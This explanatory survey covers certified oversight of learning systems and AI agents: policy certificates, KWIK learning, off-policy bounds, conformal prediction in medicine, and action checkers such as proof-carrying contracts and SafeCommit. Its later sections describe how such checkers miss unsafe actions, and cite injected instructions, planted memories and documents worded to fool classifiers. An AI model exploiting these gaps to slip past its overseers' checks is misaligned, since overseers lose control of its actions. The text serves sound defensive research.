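With certificates, the overseer can also pick the saved policy with the smallest certificate instead of drawing one at random. That certificate is no larger than the average, which is 199 / 10,000, or about 0.02.

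However, a policy that suits one patient may not suit the next. A second algorithm, ORLC-SI, takes each patient's details into account, assuming that rewards and the chances of moving between states depend on them linearly. It has only a cumulative bound. Dann and colleagues prove that on some problems it issues large certificates forever, though more and more rarely, so an overseer could never stop checking. Their example amounts to two types of patient who arrive in turn, each with a different best treatment. As data on a treatment accumulate from the type it suits, the algorithm's margin for the other type slowly grows, until it tries the wrong treatment on them again.

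### How the certificates did in simulations

Dann and colleagues tested ORLC-SI on a simulated problem with 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps per episode and rewards that depend on 10 features of the case. After two million episodes, they made previously rare cases much more common, as might happen when a regional outage changes who calls a call centre. Both the true gap and the certificates jumped. The correlation between the two over four million episodes was 0.94, although some of that may be because both shrink as the system learns. The certificates were informative long before the theory guarantees that they will be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the cumulative bound for a problem of this size is too loose to be useful until about 120 million episodes.

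A second simulation, again with 40 actions and 10 features, ran for eight million single-step episodes and gave a correlation of 0.88. When a certificate was above 0.2, the true gap was above 0.2 in just over 42% of cases, so more than half of the alarms were false. At that rate, stepping in is worthwhile if a bad episode does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as an intervention. False reassurance should be much rarer, because the proof covers that error but not false alarms.

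An overseer who flagged unfamiliar cases instead of using certificates would have missed every drop in performance in a third simulation. It had 100 actions and no case features, so every episode looked the same. Performance still dropped now and then, when the algorithm went back to a poor action to learn more about it, and the certificates rose at these points.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

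An older approach lets a system decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning. For each new case, the learner must either make a prediction accurate to within ε or say "I don't know", after which it observes the outcome. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

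In their example, an agent looks for the cheapest of three routes. It has travelled the middle route, which costs 13. An ordinary learner fits a formula to the costs seen so far, estimates 14 for each of the other routes, and takes the middle one forever, although the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the data. It finds that the data don't determine the cost of one stretch of the top route, so it tries that route and discovers that it is cheaper.

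The guarantee holds whatever order the cases arrive in, even if an adversary picks them, so it still holds after a distribution shift as long as the rule that links cases to outcomes stays the same. However, the learner may have to decline to predict many times. To predict the chance that a biased coin lands heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, the simplest KWIK learner outputs "I don't know" 738 times. Some problems require far more. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn any rule of the form "all of these conditions hold", over 40 yes-or-no features, with at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need to output "I don't know" about a million times to learn the same kind of rule.

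KWIK learning also assumes that the true rule is one of those the learner considers. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. With 10 patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so a learner that eliminates pairs says "I don't know" at most 90 times. But if two patrons start fights, the learner may give wrong answers without warning. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the assumption a major limitation and relaxes it.

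Policy certificates in a sense generalise KWIK. A KWIK learner works to a single accuracy set in advance, while a certificate is a number that the overseer can compare with any tolerance, such as 0.2 for a routine patient or 0.02 for a fragile one.

### Judging a new policy from old records

An overseer often has records from an existing policy and wants to know how good a proposed new one is before anyone runs it. Estimating this from the records is called off-policy evaluation. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's expected result that holds with a chosen confidence. The overseer can then allow the new policy only if the bound exceeds what the existing one achieves.

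The method weights each old record by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. If the old policy chose treatment A half the time and the new one chooses it 90% of the time, each use of A multiplies the record's weight by 1.8 and each use of B multiplies it by 0.2. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected result. But a record with 20 uses of A and none of B has a weight of about 127,000, so a few records can dominate the estimate. The method also needs the old policy's probabilities, which may be unknown if the old policy was a group of doctors.

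Thomas and colleagues show how much large weights can loosen a lower bound, using 100,000 records of a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. The estimate was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard formula gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 because it allows for the largest possible weighted result, about 2.5 billion. Their own formula, which caps the weighted results, gave 0.154. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. They used a twentieth of the records to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.

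They also tested the method on online advertising, with a simulator built from a large company's website data. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user, and the new policy's true value was about 0.086. With two million records, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, which showed an improvement but perhaps not one large enough to justify the cost of switching. With five million, the bound rose to 0.0803. Establishing a modest improvement can therefore take millions of records, which is practical for a busy website but not for a hospital. *PERRY* (2025) proposes computing confidence intervals from real records supplemented with synthetic ones.

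Old records contain no evidence about actions that the old policy never took. The lower bound stays valid because it effectively scores those actions as complete failures. If the new policy gives 30% of patients a drug that isn't in the records, the bound can't exceed 0.7, however good the drug is.

Partial gaps in the data matter too. Theorists measure coverage by how much more often the new policy reaches a situation than that situation appears in the records. If the new policy would put 20% of patients in a state that makes up 0.1% of the records, the ratio is 200. Steier finds that, across the theory, the data needed generally grows in proportion to such a ratio, and that when the ratio is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy and refusing deployment when coverage is poor.

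Another difficulty arises when developers test a policy on the same records they used to design it or to choose it from several. If they test 20 policies that are no better than the old one, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64% if the tests were independent. To address this, *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise when it narrows down the candidates, so that the choice depends less on quirks of the data. It also corrects the lower bounds of the remaining candidates, and keeps the existing policy if none of them passes. Its safety theorem is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the data grow without limit, not at any particular number of records.

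### Expected results and actual ones

All of these bounds concern the expected result of an episode. Dann and colleagues stress this and point out that the actual result usually can't be predicted accurately because of chance in the environment. If outcomes run from 0 to 1 and a certificate guarantees an expected outcome of at least 0.9, the patient may still have a 10% chance of complete failure. To guarantee that this chance is below 1%, the overseer would need a guaranteed expected outcome above 0.99. Even a good certificate may therefore be too weak for decisions where one failure would do great harm.

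Several papers from 2026 bound bad outcomes more directly. *StepCOPS* helps choose among fixed language models by certifying a floor that a stated share of a model's scores will exceed, rather than an average score. This helps only if the score reflects what the overseer cares about. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* considers only policies certified to keep the probability of a bad event within set limits. To build its model, it must be able to sample every action in every state at will, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely with patients. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certifies a lower bound on a measure of performance that accounts for risk, when an adversary may have disturbed the system's observations.

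### Large neural networks

The proofs for ORLC and ORLC-SI apply to systems that keep a table of states and actions, or whose environment is linear in known features. Steier warns that using linear bounds with features from a deep neural network breaks the bounds' assumptions and can give misleading confidence. One suggested check is to fit the linear model and measure its errors on new data. If the errors grow with the length of the episode, the bound doesn't apply.

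Most recent work on neural networks avoids the problem by freezing the policy first. If scores run from 0 to 1, a standard formula guarantees with 95% confidence that a frozen policy's expected score is at most 0.12 below its average over 100 independent test episodes, or 0.03 below with 2,000. The formula uses only the scores, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, ran trained policies for simulated walking robots for 100 episodes each. They used the results to train other networks to predict each policy's returns, then bounded the error of those predictions. Splitting the data into portions and using each one to refine the previous bound made the certificates much tighter. The certificates were also tighter for more skilled policies.

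Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, runs a frozen policy on up to 2,000 episodes with verified outcomes and calculates a lower bound on its performance that stays valid whenever the tester stops. In the main experiments, which used neural networks on synthetic tasks, the bound held in 551 of 560 runs, against a target of 95%. Wang also used it with small language models. Turning it into a bound on the optimality gap requires knowing an upper limit on the best achievable result. Wang could calculate that limit for synthetic tasks, but for real ones the only safe limit may be a perfect score.

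Wang proves that if two possible worlds look the same to the system but successes in one are failures in the other, no method can certify a good policy in both without verified outcomes. So the code-writing agent's own assessment of a change can't replace an end-to-end test unless the overseer has other reasons to trust that assessment.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a similar test to language models. After training, a candidate model must pass a safety test based on an upper confidence bound for its average harmfulness. The main version uses Student's t-test, which is exact only if the sum of the scores is normally distributed. This test can fail badly when harms are rare. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a test of 500 responses has about a 61% chance of finding none, and the t-test then puts the upper bound at zero.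 The paper's more cautious alternative formula would put it at about 5.5%.

The bound for a frozen policy is an average over the test cases, so the overseer gets the same figure for an unusual patient as for a typical one, whereas ORLC-SI would issue a wider certificate for the unusual patient. Bounds that adapt to each case while a large network is still learning would need much stronger theory. In 2025, Steier listed Uniform-PAC guarantees for over-parameterized models, under conditions checkable from data, as an open problem. A mistake-version IPOC bound for such models would imply a Uniform-PAC bound, so it would be at least as hard to prove.

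## Does a 95% prediction set make this decision 95% safe?

A 95% prediction set does not by itself make a decision 95% safe. In conformal prediction, the 95% is an average over many cases, and every missed outcome counts equally, however much harm the miss does. The method can produce these sets from the output of any trained model, including a large neural network. The sets vary in size, so a patient with a clear scan may get one possible diagnosis and an unusual patient four.

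### Building a prediction set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and assigns a probability to each of four findings: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity (a hazy area). A hospital has 99 calibration patients and accepts a 5% error rate.

1. For each calibration patient, the hospital calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true finding. A high score means that the model gave the truth little weight.
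2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, rounded up when the result is not a whole number. Say the threshold is 0.88.
3. For a new patient, it calculates the score of each possible finding and keeps those at or below 0.88. The set therefore contains every finding with a probability of at least 0.12.

If the model gives a new patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 20% of COVID-19, 6% of lung opacity and 4% of normal, the set is {pneumonia, COVID-19}. For a numerical outcome, such as a drop in blood pressure, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the result, which makes the set an interval around the prediction.

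If the new patient and the 99 calibration patients are exchangeable, the score of the new patient's true finding is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all their scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. When it is, at most 94 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 95th smallest calibration score, and the true finding is in the set.

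The proof uses exchangeability only to show that the 100 places are equally likely, and it doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model's prediction sets still reach 95% coverage, but they are larger.

The method needs enough calibration cases. With 18 patients, the cutoff would be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to contain every possible answer. For an error rate α, the minimum is 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. An overseer who can tolerate only a one-in-a-million risk will rarely have that many.

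### Where the misses can fall

The proof establishes marginal coverage, which is the average probability, over all cases, that the set contains the truth. In 1,000 decisions, about 50 sets may miss. If 30 of the 1,000 decisions are rare and irreversible, the sets for all 30 may be among the misses. The other 970 decisions then have 20 misses, or about 98% coverage, so overall coverage is still about 95% and the guarantee holds.

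This can easily happen with a single threshold for everyone. Suppose 3% of patients have a dangerous disease, and the model never gives that disease a probability above 10%. With a cut-off of 12%, the disease is missing from every prediction set. Calibration doesn't correct this, because only about three of the 99 calibration patients have the disease, and their high scores can all be among the four above the threshold.

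In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested a model that sorts images of skin lesions into seven conditions. Its prediction sets met the coverage target overall, but they covered ordinary moles more often than promised and every other condition less often, including melanoma, the one a doctor would least want to miss. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found a similar problem in predictions about Alzheimer's disease. Extra coverage of the well-predicted majority offset poor coverage of high-risk patients, so the overall rate didn't show how well either group was covered.

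The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. A hospital that calibrates once and then treats thousands of patients keeps whatever threshold its calibration patients produced. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on images of colon tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. With a 90% target and only 10 calibration images, 19% of calibrations gave a true coverage below 85%. That shortfall disappeared with 200 images.

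Kladny and colleagues recommend a lesser-known guarantee that applies to one fixed calibration set. For the hospital's 99 patients, it gives about 90% confidence that the true coverage is at least 92%. This guarantee separates risk from confidence, whereas the headline figure of 95% averages over both. With 1,000 calibration patients, true coverage would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the target.

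### The limits of a guarantee for each patient

Patients would rather have conditional coverage, where the 95% holds for people like them, and ideally for each combination of age, symptoms and test results. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) starts from an earlier proof that this ideal is impossible without further assumptions, because a method that promises 95% for essentially every individual patient, whatever process generates the outcomes, must give intervals of infinite expected length. When measurements vary continuously, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, so unless the overseer assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, the new patient's outcome could be anything.

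A natural compromise is to ask for 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of patients. A crude way to get this is for the hospital to use 99.5% sets, though the intervals would be much wider. If the sets miss at most 0.5% of all patients, then even if every miss falls in one such group, the group's miss rate is at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to cover every possible group of that size. To protect the 30 irreversible decisions in 1,000 this way, the overseer would need 99.85% sets and at least 666 calibration cases.

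The overseer can do better by naming the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the hospital can calculate a separate threshold for each. If they do, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for every group and give each patient the widest interval among the groups they belong to. The groups can be all the neighbourhoods of patients with similar measurements, provided that there are few measurements per patient compared with the number of cases. With more than about twice as many measurements as cases, which raw images can easily have, this method too becomes no better than the crude one.

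So the overseer must again choose a reference class, and each class needs its own data. The Alzheimer's audit restored coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a hospital with enough data to calibrate every group might do better using it to improve the model. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) instead tries to even out coverage according to how confident the model is and how highly it ranked the true outcome, so that the misses don't all fall on hard cases.

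### When the cases change

Uneven coverage also means that overall coverage can fall when the mix of cases changes. In the example with 30 irreversible decisions in 1,000, the sets miss all 30 and about 2% of the rest. If irreversible decisions rose to 10% of the total and these miss rates stayed the same, overall coverage would fall from 95% to 88%.

Mehrtens and colleagues observed this kind of failure with images of tissue that may contain tumours. Coverage met the target on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. It fell short on images from two other hospitals, and on images from the original hospitals when the researchers changed the proportion with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage. An overseer can also recalibrate after a change, but has to notice the change first and then collect the outcomes.

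Online conformal methods adjust without waiting for someone to notice. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced one in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It replaces the fixed 5% error level with a level aₜ that changes after every decision:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ × (0.05 − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen hits therefore balance one miss.

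Adding up these steps over T decisions shows that the number of misses is

0.05 × T + (a₁ − aₜ₊₁) / γ, with aₜ₊₁ taken after the last decision.

The level can't fall much below zero, because at zero the set contains everything and can't miss. If the level starts at 5%, the sets can therefore miss at most 506 times in 10,000 decisions. This bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary picked, so the cases don't need to be exchangeable.

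But the guarantee limits only the total number of misses, much as a regret bound limits total regret. These methods borrow from regret minimisation, as Hullman and colleagues note, and share its weakness. After 1,900 hits in a row, the level will have risen from 5% to 100%, and the next 100 sets could all miss, yet the miss rate over the 2,000 decisions would be exactly 5%. A method could also meet the long-run target without looking at the patients, by issuing the full list of outcomes 19 times out of 20 and an empty set once. In practice the model's scores make the sets more useful than that, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

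As with retraining, the correction comes only after a miss, so these methods suit low-stakes settings where the true outcome is soon known.

### From a set to a yes or no

Even perfect conditional coverage isn't enough to decide whether to allow an action, because the error rate also has to suit the stakes. In the code-merge example, the overseer should allow a change only if its chance of being bad is below 1%, but 4.1% of database changes are bad. A method that predicts {good} for every database change is right 95.9% of the time, so its 95% guarantee holds even within that group. An overseer who allowed all of those changes would still lose 31 per change on average. A 99% target for database changes would require the method to include "bad" in at least some of the sets.

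Mehrtens and colleagues consider it a mistake to act automatically whenever the set contains a single outcome and review only the rest, a practice they have seen in published applications. Suppose a task has two possible outcomes and a 90% target. If 90% of the sets contain both outcomes and the other 10% contain only the wrong one, coverage is exactly 90%, yet every single-outcome set is wrong. In their own skin tests, single-outcome sets were right more often than the target required. They attribute this to the network's confidence scores, which an overseer could use directly. Other methods are better suited to choosing which cases to act on automatically, because they set a confidence cut-off so that accuracy among the accepted cases meets a target with high probability.

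*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for an overseer with more than two options. For each action, the overseer finds the worst result that any outcome in the set would lead to, then chooses the action whose worst result is best. The table gives the value of each action for each X-ray finding, from 0 to 10. ChatGPT generated these values for an experiment, so they are only illustrative.

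| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| More tests | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

For the set {pneumonia, COVID-19}, the worst results are 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for more tests, so the rule selects more tests. An overseer who trusted the model's probabilities (70%, 20%, 6% and 4%) and maximised the expected value would give antibiotics, which average 7.9 against 7.3 for more tests. Following the rule lowers the average slightly but avoids a result of 3.

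The worst-case value, here 7, is a certificate. If the sets have 95% coverage, the actual result is at least as good as the certificate in 95% of cases. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing actions gives better certificates in the worst case if the overseer knows only the sets and their coverage, and the error rate is below 50%. They also show how to design the sets to maximize the average certificate.

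Unlike a policy certificate, this one holds only on average over patients, and the best design can make this limitation worse. Suppose half of all patients have a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of having pneumonia, and the other half have a 60% chance of having pneumonia and a 40% chance of having COVID-19. If the sets cover every possibility, everyone gets more tests, and the certificate is 4 for the first half and 7 for the second.

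The design can do better by using the 5% of misses it is allowed. It leaves pneumonia out of the sets for the first half of patients and sends them all home, which raises their certificate from 4 to 10. A tenth of them have pneumonia, so the misses add up to exactly 5% of all patients. The 95% guarantee still holds, but the chance of a serious mistake among the patients sent home is 10%, twice the stated rate.

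### A guarantee for each action

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by requiring the 95% guarantee separately for each action. Of the patients the system sends home, at least 95% must do as well as their certificates state, and the same applies to those who get antibiotics, quarantine or more tests. In the example, the hospital could no longer send home everyone with a 10% chance of pneumonia.

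This is harder than protecting groups named in advance, because the groups depend on the sets. A stricter threshold for quarantine enlarges some sets, which moves some patients from quarantine to more tests. That changes which patients the threshold has to cover. The algorithm therefore uses one threshold per action and adjusts them all together. The proof again relies on exchangeability.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of chest X-rays, using the four findings and the values in the table above. They trained a neural network on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%, with a target error of 5%.

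| Result | Earlier rule | Action-conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean set size (out of 4) | 3.252 | 3.373 |
| No action | 30.94% | 4.87% |
| Antibiotics | 0.68% | 1.11% |
| Quarantine | 0% | 2.72% |
| More tests | 68.38% | 91.31% |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |

The sets grew by only 3.7%, which Zhu and colleagues offer as evidence that the stronger guarantee doesn't come from excessive caution. The new rule recommended quarantine for 115 of the 4,234 test images, while the four methods they compared it with never recommended it. A method that never chooses an action has no defined error rate for that action, so it can look safe overall by avoiding the difficult option.

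Still, much of the improvement comes from caution. The sets already contained more than three of the four findings on average, and the new rule sent nine in ten patients for more tests. With these values, ordering more tests has the best worst case for every set with two or more findings. The rule can therefore choose another action only when the set contains a single finding, and ordinary conformal prediction offers no protection in that case.

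The results also fell somewhat short of the guarantee. Critical errors seem to be mainly sick patients who got no action. If they all are, the error rate among patients sent home fell from about 13% with the earlier rule to about 7% with the new one, still above the 5% target. This is consistent with a separate test, where coverage for one chosen action was 87.1% with the earlier rule and 92.7% with the new one. The theorem guarantees 95%, so the shortfall may come from the algorithm, which solves the calibration problem only approximately.

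Even when a guarantee for each action holds, it is an average over everyone who gets that action. But it gives an overseer who has to approve a quarantine a figure for quarantines alone, which safer decisions about patients who get other actions can't improve.

### How people read and use the sets

Specialists also read the sets as guarantees about individual patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% set containing diseases B and D by saying that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". This can't be right in general, because a procedure with 95% coverage can produce an empty set, which has no chance of containing the truth. If the threshold is 0.3, for example, a finding needs a probability of at least 70% to enter the set, so a patient whose most likely finding has 60% gets an empty set.

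People also have to decide how to act on a set that lists several possible diagnoses without probabilities. Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who wants the best average result and knows only the set has no single best way to decide. One plausible habit is to treat all the diagnoses as equally likely. For {pneumonia, COVID-19}, this would replace the model's 70% and 20% with 50% each. More tests would then look better on average than antibiotics, while the model's probabilities imply the reverse. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues in 2022 described more selective uses, such as checking whether the set rules out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous. That check is reasonable only if coverage is high for that condition.

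*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the sets help people in a preregistered randomised trial. Each of 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a picture shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set with about the same coverage. Both groups that had help were told the coverage.

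People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given three fixed answers. In the emotion task, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%. The gain was largest when the set contained a single answer. Larger sets were less useful. When a less efficient method raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy in the emotion task fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

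However, the model's first answer was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, and it also beat the people with sets in the name task. People with help did better than the model only in the picture task. If only accuracy mattered, the overseer should have let the model answer alone in the other two tasks. The participants were members of the public doing tasks that need no training, so the results may not carry over to doctors or engineers, who often know things that the model doesn't.

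Other studies also found modest effects. Hullman and colleagues report that in a 2024 image-labelling study, prediction sets helped most with unfamiliar kinds of images, but even on those images the gain over a list of top answers with probabilities was only four percentage points. Some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow the options before looking closely.

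Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found in 2023 that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could override it. But people who must choose from the set can't give the right answer when the set omits it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) mentions later work on this trade-off between better overall performance and harm to experts who would have done better unaided.

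People in Cresswell and colleagues' trial could override the set, and they chose an answer from it in 92% to 99% of cases, close to the stated coverage. Following the set that often is sensible on average, but for objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, people with sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

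## Can each action of an AI agent be certified before it runs?

An overseer can have each action certified before it runs, but the certificate covers only the conditions written down and the facts available to the checker. Usually, the agent proposes an action, such as a command or a payment, and a small program outside the agent, the checker, tests it against the conditions. If the action passes, the checker carries it out. Otherwise, it blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can be a large neural network that nobody understands, because the overseer has to trust only the checker, the conditions and whatever stops the agent from bypassing the checker.

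The tests can be simple. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) checked 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) for errors such as bad syntax, missing programs and unknown options. The check caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. It catches mistakes with little effort, but a valid command can still delete the wrong folder. Some systems instead ask another language model to criticise the plan, which the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also counts as verification. That may help, but it doesn't give the overseer a proof or a bound.

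### Conditions before and after each action

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives every action a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete draft notes more than 30 days old and merge the rest. Before a deletion, the file must exist, be more than 30 days old, belong to the user and lie inside the area where the agent may work. Afterwards, the file must be gone and everything else unchanged.

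The agent proposes to delete a 52-day-old file of meeting notes. All the preconditions hold, so the program deletes the file and checks the result. The agent then proposes to delete a design document that belongs to the whole team. The ownership condition fails, so the program blocks the deletion. The program carries out seven of the nine proposed deletions, and the agent merges the remaining notes.

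Koomullil proves that every step in a certified sequence meets its declared conditions, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. This guarantee is prospective for the preconditions. The postcondition is checked after the action, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm unless the program first tries the action on a copy. The proof also can't show that the conditions are right. If the system wrongly listed the user as the owner of the team's document, the deletion would pass.

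Koomullil tested the checker on five file-management tasks with GPT-5 as the agent. The original plan was to mislead the agent with malicious instructions, but GPT-5 refused them more than 95% of the time, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly to test the checker independently of the agent's refusals. The checker blocked 12 of them (67%), short of the 95% target set in advance. A list of forbidden command patterns blocked 5 (28%).

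None of the six unsafe actions that got through broke a declared condition. Five were deletions within a limit of five per task, and the checker blocked the sixth deletion. The other unsafe action moved a recently changed file, and the conditions for moving files didn't cover age. The guarantee therefore held in the test even though a third of the unsafe actions passed. The checker blocked none of six legitimate but destructive actions, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 40%.

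### Letting the agent supply the proof

Preconditions become hard to write when an action's safety depends on what the agent has already done. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) ask the overseer to state only what must remain true. The agent must then prove that each action keeps it true.

In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. With each request, it submits a proof that these limits will hold whatever the result. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the request. The Airlock also holds the passport, so the agent can't send it any other way.

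The agent has to find each proof, which may be difficult, but checking a proof is easy and doesn't require trusting the agent. The agent can divide the €2,000 between bookings as it likes. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it can't prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. When a message tells it to send the passport to an unknown address, it can't prove that the address is approved. The Airlock blocks both requests without having to detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

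Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the Airlock is secure and the tool descriptions are accurate, so a booking service that charged an undeclared fee could still break the budget. The ratings come from a language model, and the contract treats them as correct. It therefore guarantees the family a hotel with a recorded rating of at least 7, which may not be a good hotel.

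### When the facts are uncertain

Some conditions depend on facts the checker can't be sure of, such as whether a file contains confidential data. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate how high the chance of breaking a rule could be, given what the checker knows.

Suppose an agent wants to send an outside company a file that combines files A and B. A classifier gives A a 90% chance of containing sensitive data and B a 20% chance. The agent has already run a redaction tool on A, but the tool fails 10% of the time. The combined file is sensitive if A is sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B is sensitive. If all these events were independent, the chance would be

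1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 27.2%.

But the tool may fail exactly when A is sensitive, and those failures may occur when B is clean. The worst case is therefore

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 30%.

An overseer who blocks transfers at 30% or more would stop this one, unless they assumed independence. The error from that assumption can be much larger. If the redaction tool is run twice on the same file and misses the same names both times, the failure rate stays at 10%, but assuming independence would put it at 1%.

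The exact calculation doubles in size with every fact, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation, which they prove never underestimates the worst-case risk. Any action allowed on this basis is therefore within the risk limit if the input probabilities are right. These probabilities come from tests of the tools, and the proof assumes that attackers can't influence the tools' errors. An attacker could break that assumption by wording a document so that the classifier overlooks it.

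In tests on two collections of recorded agent runs, with a risk limit of 20%, the method caught every violation without a false alarm. A method that assumed independence missed 40% of violations in one collection and 12% in the other. The new checks took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, a "violation" here meant that the exact worst-case risk was above the limit, and the researchers generated the input probabilities at random. The theorem already implies that the method will catch all such cases, so the new finding is that the approximation is tight enough to avoid false alarms. The tests don't measure how many real leaks the method would prevent.

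Long runs are a problem because the worst-case probability of breaking a rule can rise to 100%. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 100%, compared with 64% if the chances are independent. The checker would then have to block the transfer or ask a person. Agents also write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody can describe in advance.

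### Acting only when every possibility is safe

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) addresses agents that act on memories that may be out of date or planted by an attacker. For example, an agent remembers that a folder holds only temporary files and that it should send a note to a certain address when the work is done. SafeCommit lists the situations that the evidence still allows: the memories are correct, the folder now holds shared results, or the address is false. Deleting the folder is unsafe in the second situation and sending the note is unsafe in the third, so SafeCommit allows neither.

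The program then looks for a harmless check that would rule out whatever is blocking an action, such as finding out who owns the folder. It lets an action go ahead only when the action is safe in every situation it has not ruled out. If no check helps, the program waits, asks a person or gives up.

The list is a conformal prediction set, so it contains the true situation with probability at least 1 − α. An action that is safe in every listed situation can be unsafe only if the true situation is missing from the list, and the chance of that is at most α. If there is a chance β that the program never considers the true situation, the bound on the chance of an unsafe action rises to α + β.

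Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulator with three to six possible situations per task and a target α of 5%.

| Rule | Tasks ending in an unsafe action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible situation | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% |

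Without checks, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2% of tasks, and about 5.3% of the actions it took were unsafe, slightly above the 5% target. The theorem still held, because the target is an average over all tasks, including those where SafeCommit did nothing.

When Akewar and Ranjan left the true situation off the original list in about 10% of tasks, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. Further checks can't correct this, because they only distinguish between situations already on the list. The researchers can set this omission rate, β, in a simulator, but it would be very hard to estimate in real use.

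### Bounds on harm from a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't. For a system that designs medicines, the specification might limit how harmful a proposed molecule can be.

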